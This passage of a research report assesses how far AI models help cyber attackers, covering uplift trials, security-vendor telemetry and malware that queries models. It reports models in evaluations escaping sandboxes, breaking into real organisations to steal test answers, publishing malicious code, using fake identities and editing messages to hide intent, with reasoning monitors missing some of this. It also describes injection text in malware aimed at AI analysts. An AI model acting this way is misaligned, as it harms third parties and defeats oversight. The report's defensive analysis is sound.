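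The best comparison with existing attack tools comes from defenders' observations rather than an experiment. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that since September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers using AI-driven hacking frameworks, which their makers designed for testing a company's defences. According to the NCSC, the flaws they exploit are not new, and the tools the AI agents use give no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but there is little sign so far that they enable attacks that were impossible before.

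The NCSC also says that these frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This is consistent with tests that did not penalize models for setting off alerts. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed with more attention to stealth.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several models attacked real organisations by accident while developers were testing them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls this cheating, because the models broke in to steal the answers to the test.

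The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had each broken into a real organisation's systems. According to the test instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

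In the first three cases, the models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Google's and Meta's models also reached real systems that summer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most break-ins across the four companies relied on similarly simple methods.

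Unlike benchmarks, these incidents involved targets that nobody had prepared for a test. They show that models can work on an attack for many hours without help and get into real organisations. They are weaker evidence of uplift, since an attacker with ordinary tools could also have tried weak passwords. OpenAI's case differs in technique, because its models needed a flaw that nobody had reported. The incidents also don't give a success rate, because most test runs gave the models no reason to go near a real system.

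Detection often failed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached after the first three incidents had not noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The repository's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it. One of them was a security company's malware scanner. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

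None of this shows skill at evasion. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the activity in any of its four cases, so the victims missed activity that wasn't hidden. When Anthropic later tested its own monitors on the incidents, the new ones that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But another kind, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify everything as not real. Criminals who run an open model on their own computers would face no such monitors.

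A separate incident at AISI did involve some concealment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which models were deliberately given internet access. In 10 of these runs, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for almost all of these actions. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project, used fake identities to press for its approval, and edited its earlier messages to look harmless when someone objected. The project's maintainer refused the code.

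AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July. General network monitoring, rather than anyone watching the tests, detected the activity because the model used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and by October could resume most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

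### The same ability in defenders' hands

Defenders reply that a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests both uses with 920 tasks in which a model has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write a fix. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of their cloud research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real problems.

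Software makers seem to be fixing flaws much faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne says major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in October 2026. Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

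A fix also protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. If models make it quicker to write exploits for published flaws, companies have less time to update. The sources that report record numbers of fixes don't measure how quickly companies install them, which matters most here.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A company that lets a model change its live systems risks breaking them, while an attacker loses little from a failed attempt. At that time, observers had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in fixes. By late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

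Willison argues that defenders are worse off when only some people can use the most capable models. Early access may give only a short advantage. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. If the gap holds, defenders have roughly half a year to fix what the best closed models can find before attackers can run similarly capable open models themselves.

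## Trials that compare people with and without a model

In most experiments so far, researchers either operated the model themselves or let it work alone, so it is hard to tell how much the model would help someone else. For example, in the *LLMalMorph* experiment, an expert repaired the code that failed to compile, a step where a novice might have got stuck. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many in each group succeed.

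Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, for instance in skill. Both groups also need the internet and ordinary hacking tools, so that the trial doesn't partly measure the value of being able to look things up. Under these conditions, the difference between the groups' results estimates uplift directly, unlike a benchmark score.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run studies of this kind. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials and six were about biology. The median study had 110 participants. Some control groups had only a search engine, while others could consult human experts, so an uplift of 10 points in one trial may not mean the same as 10 points in another.

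### Meta's study of 62 employees

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early study of hacking with a model, Meta tested its own Llama 3 405B with 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems, usually to test them), and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Everyone worked for an hour without the model and then for an hour with it. Only the order of the two tasks was random, so this was not a randomised trial of the model. Each task was to take over a computer on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking, and the site rated both computers as easy. The researchers divided the work into four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants had a search engine throughout, and in the second hour they could also use the model as a chatbot, with no moderation.

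The novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases (26%) without the model and 39 of 124 (31%) with it, a relative increase of 22%. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 34% of the time for novices and 75% for experts. No novice gained full control of a computer in either hour.

The fixed order makes these small differences even harder to interpret. Participants could apply what they learned in the first hour to the second, which would make the model look better than it was. But some sessions overran into other meetings, and some people didn't like to interrupt the chatbot while it was writing, which would make the model look worse. Wan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model, chance or bias caused the differences.

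Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they had learned faster with the model, but these opinions had almost no correlation with how much time they had actually saved. Attackers who say that a model helps them may also be mistaken.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial randomly assigns 31 people to each group, and that 30% succeed without the model and 45% with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is:

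*1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 31 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.24, or 24 points*

The result is compatible with anything from a slight drop of 9 points in the success rate to a gain of 39 points, which would more than double it. The trial found no significant uplift, but its estimate was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one.

The trial would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had about a third of that total, and splitting the participants into novices and experts makes the groups even smaller.

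### RAND's randomised trial

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran the main public trial on hacking for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned half of the 157 participants to work with AI and half to work without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in security.

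The participants attempted three chains of tasks, each making up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. The effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter, but this one could be due to chance. If novices made up half of the participants, the margin of error would be around 20 points for most success rates. The finding that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates.

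AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding". The model seems to have given people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison includes only people who finished, and any weaker participants who finished only because they had AI were probably slow, so the figures may understate the time it saved.

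### Novices and experts

A university study of reverse engineering, a related skill, found a much larger benefit for novices. Reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without its source code. Analysts use it to understand malware, and attackers use it to find flaws. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, and chose at random which one each person would analyse with a model's help. This avoids the main weakness of Meta's design, in which people always had the model second. According to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), the default model was GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old when the results appeared.

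With the model, novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98%, to roughly the level of the experts, who hardly improved. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) defines this rate as a person's score for understanding the program divided by the time taken, so a novice could double it by understanding just as much in half the time. The model was most useful for recognising well-known algorithms. It sometimes misled experts, especially about where a program had security flaws. Participants could only read the code, not run it, and had no other advanced tools. With a normal set of tools, both experts and novices might have done better without the model.

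Competition results point the other way. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day Hack The Box contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Across all skill levels, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, and elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many. Less skilled teams did worse. But the organisers did not assign the agents at random, and elite teams that had already set up AI agents were probably unusually capable or well prepared, which could explain much of the 4.1-fold difference.

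Hack The Box published more results in August 2026. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges. Comparing the two best teams provides very little evidence of how much AI helps a typical team.

Both patterns may be real. A chatbot that explains the basics is most useful to someone who lacks them, while an agent that carries out long tasks may need someone who can direct it and notice when it goes wrong. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of an in-person contest, found that experts gave the model more technical detail and got better results, while novices' weaker prompts led to errors and failed tasks. If experts benefit more because they direct agents better, their advantage should shrink as agents need less direction.

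### Practice, refusals and time

One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that someone who has never used a model may get little from it in a trial and much more six months later. A trial that recruits such people measures how much a model helps people who are new to AI, who may be quite unlike criminals who use it every day. Some researchers train participants first, or make sure that both groups contain similar numbers of experienced users. Everyone in the reverse-engineering study had used models for this kind of work before, which may be one reason the novices gained so much.

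Refusals also reduce the measured effect. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what people could do with commercial models and their safeguards. Meta's chatbot was unmoderated, so its users were closer to the position of an attacker who runs an open model. Refusal rates can also change during a trial. Another interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, had seen the same commercial model refuse more often after an update.

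Meta gave its participants an hour per task and RAND allowed up to eight, while a real attacker may have weeks. With more time, people might learn to use a model better, but the control group might also work out the answer without one. Longer trials also make it easier for the control group to cheat, since anyone can open a chatbot at home. Researchers try to prevent this with restricted laptops, or they let people admit to cheating without penalty and exclude their data.

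### Results that age quickly

RAND's results were already out of date when it published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using two of Anthropic's publicly available models from early 2026. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

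No novices took part in this test, so applying its results to the "novices" in the title is an inference, though a reasonable one when the agent does nearly all the work. One model also saved some time by building on progress another had left on a target. Even so, the two RAND studies together are stronger evidence than either alone. People without AI almost never completed the harder chains in the trial, but an agent could complete them in the later test. The uplift on those tasks is probably very large for someone who can install the agent.

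Similarly, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 trial of biology laboratory work and found that the models had often given participants wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right.

The way people use models has changed too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who mostly relied on automated workflows instead of asking a chatbot questions, although its estimates of uplift are judgments about individual cases, with no control group. A trial takes months to run, and researchers must recruit new people to repeat it on a new model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people do with AI now from how well they would do after a few years of practice with it, and a trial can measure only the first.

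### Evasion is missing

No public trial measures whether a model helps people evade malware detection. Unpublished trials may exist, because researchers on three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed did not expect to publish, for security or commercial reasons. AI developers have published few human trials on any dangerous ability. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed only one from the seven developers it covered, a bioweapons trial by Anthropic with 8 to 10 people per group.

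*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the human test closest to this report's subject. Amazon's security staff tried to get the model to help them develop malware that no scanner would flag and that would get past EDR products. When the conversation turned to advanced techniques, the model deflected the requests or content filters intervened. Amazon concluded that the model was below its threshold for dangerous cyber capability. But the paper doesn't report detection rates or the number of attempts, and the test had no control group. It provides some evidence about Nova Premier's safeguards but almost none about how much the model could have helped without them.

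Two evaluations of GPT-5 did not measure how much the model helps people evade detection. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* covers tests that included evasion, but the model worked without human participants. RAND's trial had people use GPT-5 but did not measure evasion.

RAND's trial is the closest in design to a test of evasion, but its 18-point gain doesn't show how much a model would help with evasion. Its targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues now call for tests with active defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Novices without AI also had to learn each step of RAND's attack chains, whereas in an evasion trial they could disguise a file with a free packer or a paid crypting service. That could make the uplift for evasion smaller, though a current agent might add more than the chatbots of 2025 did.

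The reverse-engineering result doesn't show that models help attackers evade detection either, because understanding a program faster is different from disguising one. Faster understanding helps malware analysts as well as attackers.

To measure evasion directly, researchers would have to give both groups a packer, check that every file still worked, and test the files against the same security product in the same state. They would also have to ask people, including novices, to produce working malware. That may be one reason nobody has published such a trial.

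## AI-linked malware found in real attacks

Security companies can look for signs of AI in the malware that reaches their customers. Their telemetry covers criminals and spies, who don't take part in trials and who have real targets, money at stake and no time limit. But it has no control group, and it includes an attack only if a product or an analyst notices something.

### Twelve files out of 405

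Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) measures how much of this malware reached protected computers. The team collected 405 AI-linked files from its company's sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research. Its criteria were deliberately broad. A file qualified if a model had helped write it, if it used a model while running, or even if it only had "ChatGPT" in its name.

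Unit 42 then searched for the files in Palo Alto Networks' EDR records from December 2024 to June 2025. Twelve of the 405 (3%) had appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 had triggered alerts. The team also searched the files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent to the company's sandbox in the year to June 2025, and found between 15 and 20 of the 405.

According to Unit 42, the other files were mostly research prototypes, copies that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, and ordinary malware branded as AI. Unit 42 doesn't say how many belonged to each group, but some of its evidence is convincing. Many of the prototypes attacked only the computer they ran on or a private network, and some ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money.

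Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that existing products therefore catch AI-enabled malware the same way they catch other malware. Kovacs (2026) summarizes the finding in the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

The 12 files are a thin basis for that conclusion, because most of the families they came from have only a loose connection to AI-written code:

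| Malware | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, a ransomware program | 8 | Several research teams judged that a model had helped to write it |
| A fake recipe app | 1 | Attackers presented it as an AI application |
| Oyster, which gives outsiders access | 1 | Unit 42 says that attackers use AI to write such installers, but gives no evidence for this one |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reporting linked it to an AI-enabled chain of infection |
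| A fake component of a security product | 1 | It arrived alongside lures with AI branding |

(Unit 42's text mentions seven versions of FunkSec, but its list of files contains eight, the number needed to reach 12.)

The evidence about AI-written code on customers' computers comes largely from one ransomware program, FunkSec. Its developer compiled eight versions in the first six days of January 2025, and Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance. But a programmer can make a new version by changing one setting and compiling again, so the pace doesn't require a model. To evade detection, FunkSec tried to switch off the antivirus product built into Windows, which is also an ordinary method.

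The fake recipe app came closer to evading detection than any other file whose handling Unit 42 describes in detail. It reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. A digital signature made it look like legitimate software and at first suppressed static detection. The EDR product then picked up two warning signs, a rare signer and contents so random that they were probably packed or encrypted, and the sandbox confirmed that the file was malicious. Attackers had signed and packed malware for years before they had code models, so the app's partial success is not evidence that code models help attackers evade detection.

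### What the telemetry leaves out

The records end in June 2025, 14 months before Unit 42 published its count. All the models Wang and colleagues tested on ExploitGym came out after that June. The count is therefore weak evidence of what attackers can do with current models, or even with those available when Unit 42 published it.

Unit 42 doesn't say when it collected the 405 files. If it was still collecting them after June 2025, any file that attackers created later could not appear in the records, so the 3% is too low.

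The search also looked for exact copies. An attacker who uses a model to write a fresh variant for each victim would send a customer a file that differs from the one on VirusTotal, and the search would not find it. It would miss exactly the use of AI that matters most for evasion. (It would equally miss a file that an attacker had packed again.)

Unit 42 also made no comparison with ordinary malware. Palo Alto Networks protects only a small share of the world's computers, so perhaps only a few percent of 405 ordinary malicious files from the same sources would have appeared too. Without that figure, the 3% can't show that AI-linked malware is less likely than other malware to reach a victim.

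The perfect detection record is also limited because a file could enter the collection only after someone had identified it as malicious and connected it with AI. The collection therefore excludes any malware that the company's products and analysts all missed.

Twelve files would be a small sample even without this problem. If a product missed 22% of such files, it would still catch all 12 of a random sample about one time in 20:

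*0.78¹² ≈ 0.05*

Eight of the files are versions of one program, so counting five families is probably fairer. By the same calculation, detecting all five is still consistent with a miss rate of about 45%.

An alert also doesn't always mean the product stopped the attack. Unit 42 says Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, but it also mentions alerts for FunkSec versions that "executed on an endpoint", so some seem to have started running. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the result. Its count may still be right, but nobody outside the company can check it.

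Unit 42's claim about behaviour is still plausible for the malware it saw, since ransomware has to encrypt files whether a person or a model wrote it. But as Unit 42 describes them, none of the five families called a model while running, so they aren't evidence of how well EDR products detect malware that does.

### Larger counts with weaker labels

The security company Arctic Wolf got a more worrying result from a much larger collection. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it found 22,331 files in malware repositories that matched its rules for spotting AI-written code or the use of a model. When collected, 39% of them (about 8,700) had no detections from signature-based antivirus products, and only 16% had 40 or more detections.

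The label "AI-assisted" is uncertain for most of these files. The rules matched features typical of language models' output, such as long tutorial-style comments, leftover disclaimers and emoji. Two emoji rules produced 39% of the matches, but human programmers use emoji too. The rules also miss files from which attackers have deleted these features. Arctic Wolf's analysts examined only 92 files by hand, chosen for variety rather than at random.

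Some of the undetected files may not have warranted an alert. Arctic Wolf describes a small group of programs that failed immediately because the model had made them depend on a component that doesn't exist. The company doesn't say how many of the 8,700 worked, or whether anyone confirmed that each was malicious.

Newness could explain much of the rest, as it probably did for the model-written programs that Saha and Shukla scanned. To find out whether AI added anything, Arctic Wolf would have needed a comparison group of new malicious scripts written without AI.

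The nearest available figure comes from WatchGuard, another security company. According to BriefGlance's *WatchGuard Report Shows 1,548% Surge in New Malware*, 23% of the malware that WatchGuard detected in the second half of 2025 had got past its signatures. That is well below Arctic Wolf's 39%, even though Arctic Wolf's condition seems stricter, because every signature-based product had to miss the file. But WatchGuard counted files that another of its defences had identified as malware, while Arctic Wolf counted files that matched its AI rules. The gap could reflect better evasion, or simply more harmless and broken files in Arctic Wolf's collection.

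Arctic Wolf agrees with Unit 42 about behavioural detection. It ran some of the malware in a laboratory, and its own product blocked most of it before it could start. Other tools detected much of what the rest did, such as scheduling tasks and contacting the attacker's server. Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many files it tested or exactly what share it caught. It also sells these tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that signatures miss a lot of malware and that behavioural detection catches it.

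Monthly submissions rose from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which Arctic Wolf attributes to the spread of DeepSeek's R1 model, and then stayed between about 1,300 and 2,500. Attackers may have slowed their adoption of AI, or newer models and more careful users may leave fewer of the traces that the rules detect, but the monthly counts aren't enough to determine which.

Kaspersky makes a stronger claim about evasion but offers less data to support it. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reports findings that the antivirus company presented in August. Among the trends Kaspersky lists is the use of models to rewrite malware in a different programming language or with a different structure, which it says makes the malware harder to detect and quicker to deploy. The published findings include no detection rates for rewritten malware and no count of AI-linked files. The millions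 of blocked attacks reported alongside them cover web threats of every kind.

Kaspersky gives two examples of AI-assisted development: the FunkSec ransomware and the 2025 Revenge Hotels campaign. FunkSec also dominates Unit 42's 12 files, so the two companies' evidence overlaps. In Revenge Hotels, attackers used models to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware. Both cases show that attackers use models to write malware, but neither includes evidence that code written without them would have been easier to detect.

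Counts of malicious files also miss a large share of attacks. Attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in 2025, according to a report by the security company CrowdStrike, summarised by TechBriefly (2026). But 82% of CrowdStrike's detections that year involved no malware, because intruders increasingly log in with stolen passwords. Any help a model gave them with that would not show up in a collection of malicious files.

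### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware that asks a model for instructions during an attack could change what it does as well as how it looks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November of that year, describes five malware families with new AI features. Four of them call a model:

| Family | What the model does | Status in November 2025 | Ordinary alternative |
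|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental | A packer, an obfuscator or a crypting service |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Seen in attacks on Ukraine | Commands written in advance |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for secrets | Seen in attacks | A search program with a fixed list of terms |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that find, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept | Ordinary ransomware |

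PROMPTFLUX bears most directly on evasion. Its author wanted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the whole program so that signatures would stop matching it. One version was meant to do this every hour. But the program was unfinished, so there was no successful evasion to measure. In some samples the author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network.

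Even a finished PROMPTFLUX would have had disadvantages compared with a crypting service. It would have faced the reliability problem that Netskope found in its tests. It also depended on access that Google could cut off, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

By contrast, Google found in June 2025 that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator. In the background, it queries an open model hosted by Hugging Face for Windows commands, runs them without checking them, and sends the results to the attackers.

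The attackers could have put the same commands in the program from the start, so the model gave them no new way to steal documents. It may have helped the malware evade static detection, because a scanner won't find the commands in the file. But the scanner will find the prompt that requests them, which a signature can match just as well, and monitoring tools can detect the traffic to Hugging Face. Later versions of PROMPTSTEAL included more obfuscation, so its developers evidently didn't rely on the model alone to hide it. Google doesn't report whether any security product failed to detect the malware.

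QUIETVAULT steals login tokens that software developers use, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. A model may recognise a password where a fixed search would miss it, which would help attackers with theft rather than evasion.

NYU researchers built PROMPTLOCK as a prototype, and the security company ESET initially mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. The mistake supports Unit 42's point that a sample in a public collection is weak evidence of an attack.

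The fifth family, FRUITSHELL, gives attackers remote control of a computer. It contains text meant to mislead AI systems that analyse malware, but it doesn't use a model to write code.

Later malware leaves more decisions to models. Google Cloud describes PROMPTSPY, which uses a model to interpret the state of the victim's system and generate commands to suit it. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action. It can continue if one of them becomes unavailable, so it depends less on any one provider than PROMPTFLUX did. Attackers have usually made such decisions themselves and sent commands to the infected computer, or written fixed rules into the malware.

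Attackers also use models outside the malware on the victim's computer. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team, found attackers controlling infected machines through a system with built-in AI. Fetterman (2026), in *Appraisal by AI*, describes VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and then deletes itself. Models profile the victims and rank their most valuable assets. This could save a criminal hours of sorting, but it happens after the theft and makes the program no harder to detect.

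Talos now tracks such cases with a set of research tools that Fetterman released in September (*Introducing CAIRN*, 2026). Establishing that the AI in a piece of malware works takes much more investigation than finding it there, according to the notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the Beers with Talos podcast featuring Fetterman.

### Code that a model helped to write

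Researchers usually infer from a piece of malware's style that a model wrote it. Cisco Talos has more direct evidence from AI chat logs and coding sessions that hackers accidentally exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), attackers of all skill levels used mostly closed commercial models to write software and malware and to look for flaws. Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* adds that novices used AI to put together malware full of bugs.

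The logs establish the authorship of these attackers' programs but not how much the model helped, since they can't show what the same people would have managed without it or whether the programs got past any defences. The *LLMalMorph* variants also had bugs, though agents that test their own work should produce fewer bugs.

A script from an intrusion on 3 June 2026 is the clearest published example of a one-off tool. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* that the security company Huntress recovered the script from a victim's network and rebuilt it. The script mapped the victim's Active Directory, which many companies use to manage users, computers and permissions. It found the central server, listed the accounts and machines, and produced spreadsheets and a formatted report.

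SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports why Huntress thinks a model wrote the malicious script. It contained a placeholder where a real server name belonged, several backup methods for the same job, and needlessly colourful output. A model is the most likely explanation, but these signs are not proof, since people also write overcomplicated scripts and copy templates without filling them in.

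The rest of the attack was conventional. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, copied tools to the computer, ran the script, and sent data out through legitimate cloud software. Free programs for mapping such networks have existed for years, and Windows' built-in administration commands can produce much of the same information. The model may have saved the attacker some time, but it did not make a new kind of attack possible.

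The script might have helped the attacker avoid detection. Antivirus products recognise many well-known mapping tools, but they could not have had a signature for a new script. SC Media concludes that one-off scripts make signature-based antivirus ineffective, but it infers this from the script's novelty and mentions no product that scanned the script and missed it. An attacker who wrote such a script by hand, or disguised a known tool with an obfuscator, might have had the same advantage.

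Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to hide malware, using decoy code written by a model. Google links this malware to suspected Russian groups and says that such AI-assisted development helps attackers get past defences. Obfuscators have long added useless code for the same purpose. A model might write more natural-looking decoys, but Google describes only the method and doesn't compare detection rates.

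A model may have contributed more in another case from the same research. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google has for the first time seen a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped develop. Such an exploit, which targets an unknown flaw, is much harder to get by ordinary means than a disguise for a file, but it helps an attacker break in rather than evade detection afterwards.

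### Attacks that are faster but not quieter

In some cases from late 2026, agents carried out large parts of an attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's researchers found a campaign in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud computer, then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited flaws without human input, though fixes for those flaws already existed.

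These agents can be easy to notice. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes attackers who used an AI hacking framework and ran more than 270 commands in an hour, leaving signs that defenders can look for. Britain's NCSC also considers such frameworks noisy.

But a fast attack can succeed even if it sets off alarms. It only has to satisfy this condition:

*time the attacker needs < time defenders take to notice and respond*

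In a made-up example, a security team takes 30 minutes to investigate an alert and isolate a computer. The team can stop an attacker who needs two hours to reach the company's data. But if an AI agent does the same work in seven minutes, then even with perfect detection, the data is stolen before the team can isolate the computer.

ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) summarises an investigation Microsoft published on 1 December. Attackers using an AI platform built for penetration testing reached an internet provider's customer records within seven minutes and had placed malicious programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. When those servers couldn't connect outside the network, the attackers set up a relay inside it within minutes. Microsoft found the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government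 body, a national rail operator and two universities. Microsoft says AI assisted parts of the work but doesn't call the attacks fully autonomous.

Ordinary scripts can also be very fast. According to CrowdStrike figures in TechBriefly's summary, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. But a fixed script stops when it meets something unexpected, whereas an agent can try another route as quickly as it tried the first. A skilled person could also have built the relay, but probably not as fast. The agent seems to have helped mainly by saving time, which makes products that block an attack automatically more important than products that alert a person.

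Telemetry is also poor at showing who or what is in control. Microsoft said that an AI agent drove an attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computers remotely. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found that Huntress' own telemetry was consistent with that, but what it showed was an operator steering scripted tools. The telemetry contains the commands that reached a computer, and a person, a script or an agent can send the same commands.

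### Text meant to mislead AI analysts

Some attackers now target the AI systems that defenders use to examine suspicious files. They add text that a model will read during analysis but that does nothing when the malware runs. FRUITSHELL, for instance, contains a false statement that the program is harmless.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 samples from four malware families, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. FRUITSHELL's note appeared word for word in nine other scripts, by at least four attackers. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. The text has to be readable to have any effect, so defenders can always search for it.

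ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes another version of the idea, a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a decoy request for dangerous information, apparently to make a model refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that no public report names a model or security product that this trick defeated.

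Talos has therefore shown that the technique sometimes works in tests, but nobody has shown it working in a real attack. A model that gives the wrong answer is only one part of a company's defences, and a cautious company would send any file its model refused to examine to a human analyst. The technique also doesn't count as help from a code model, because anyone can type a misleading comment without one.

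### Faster development or weaker signatures?

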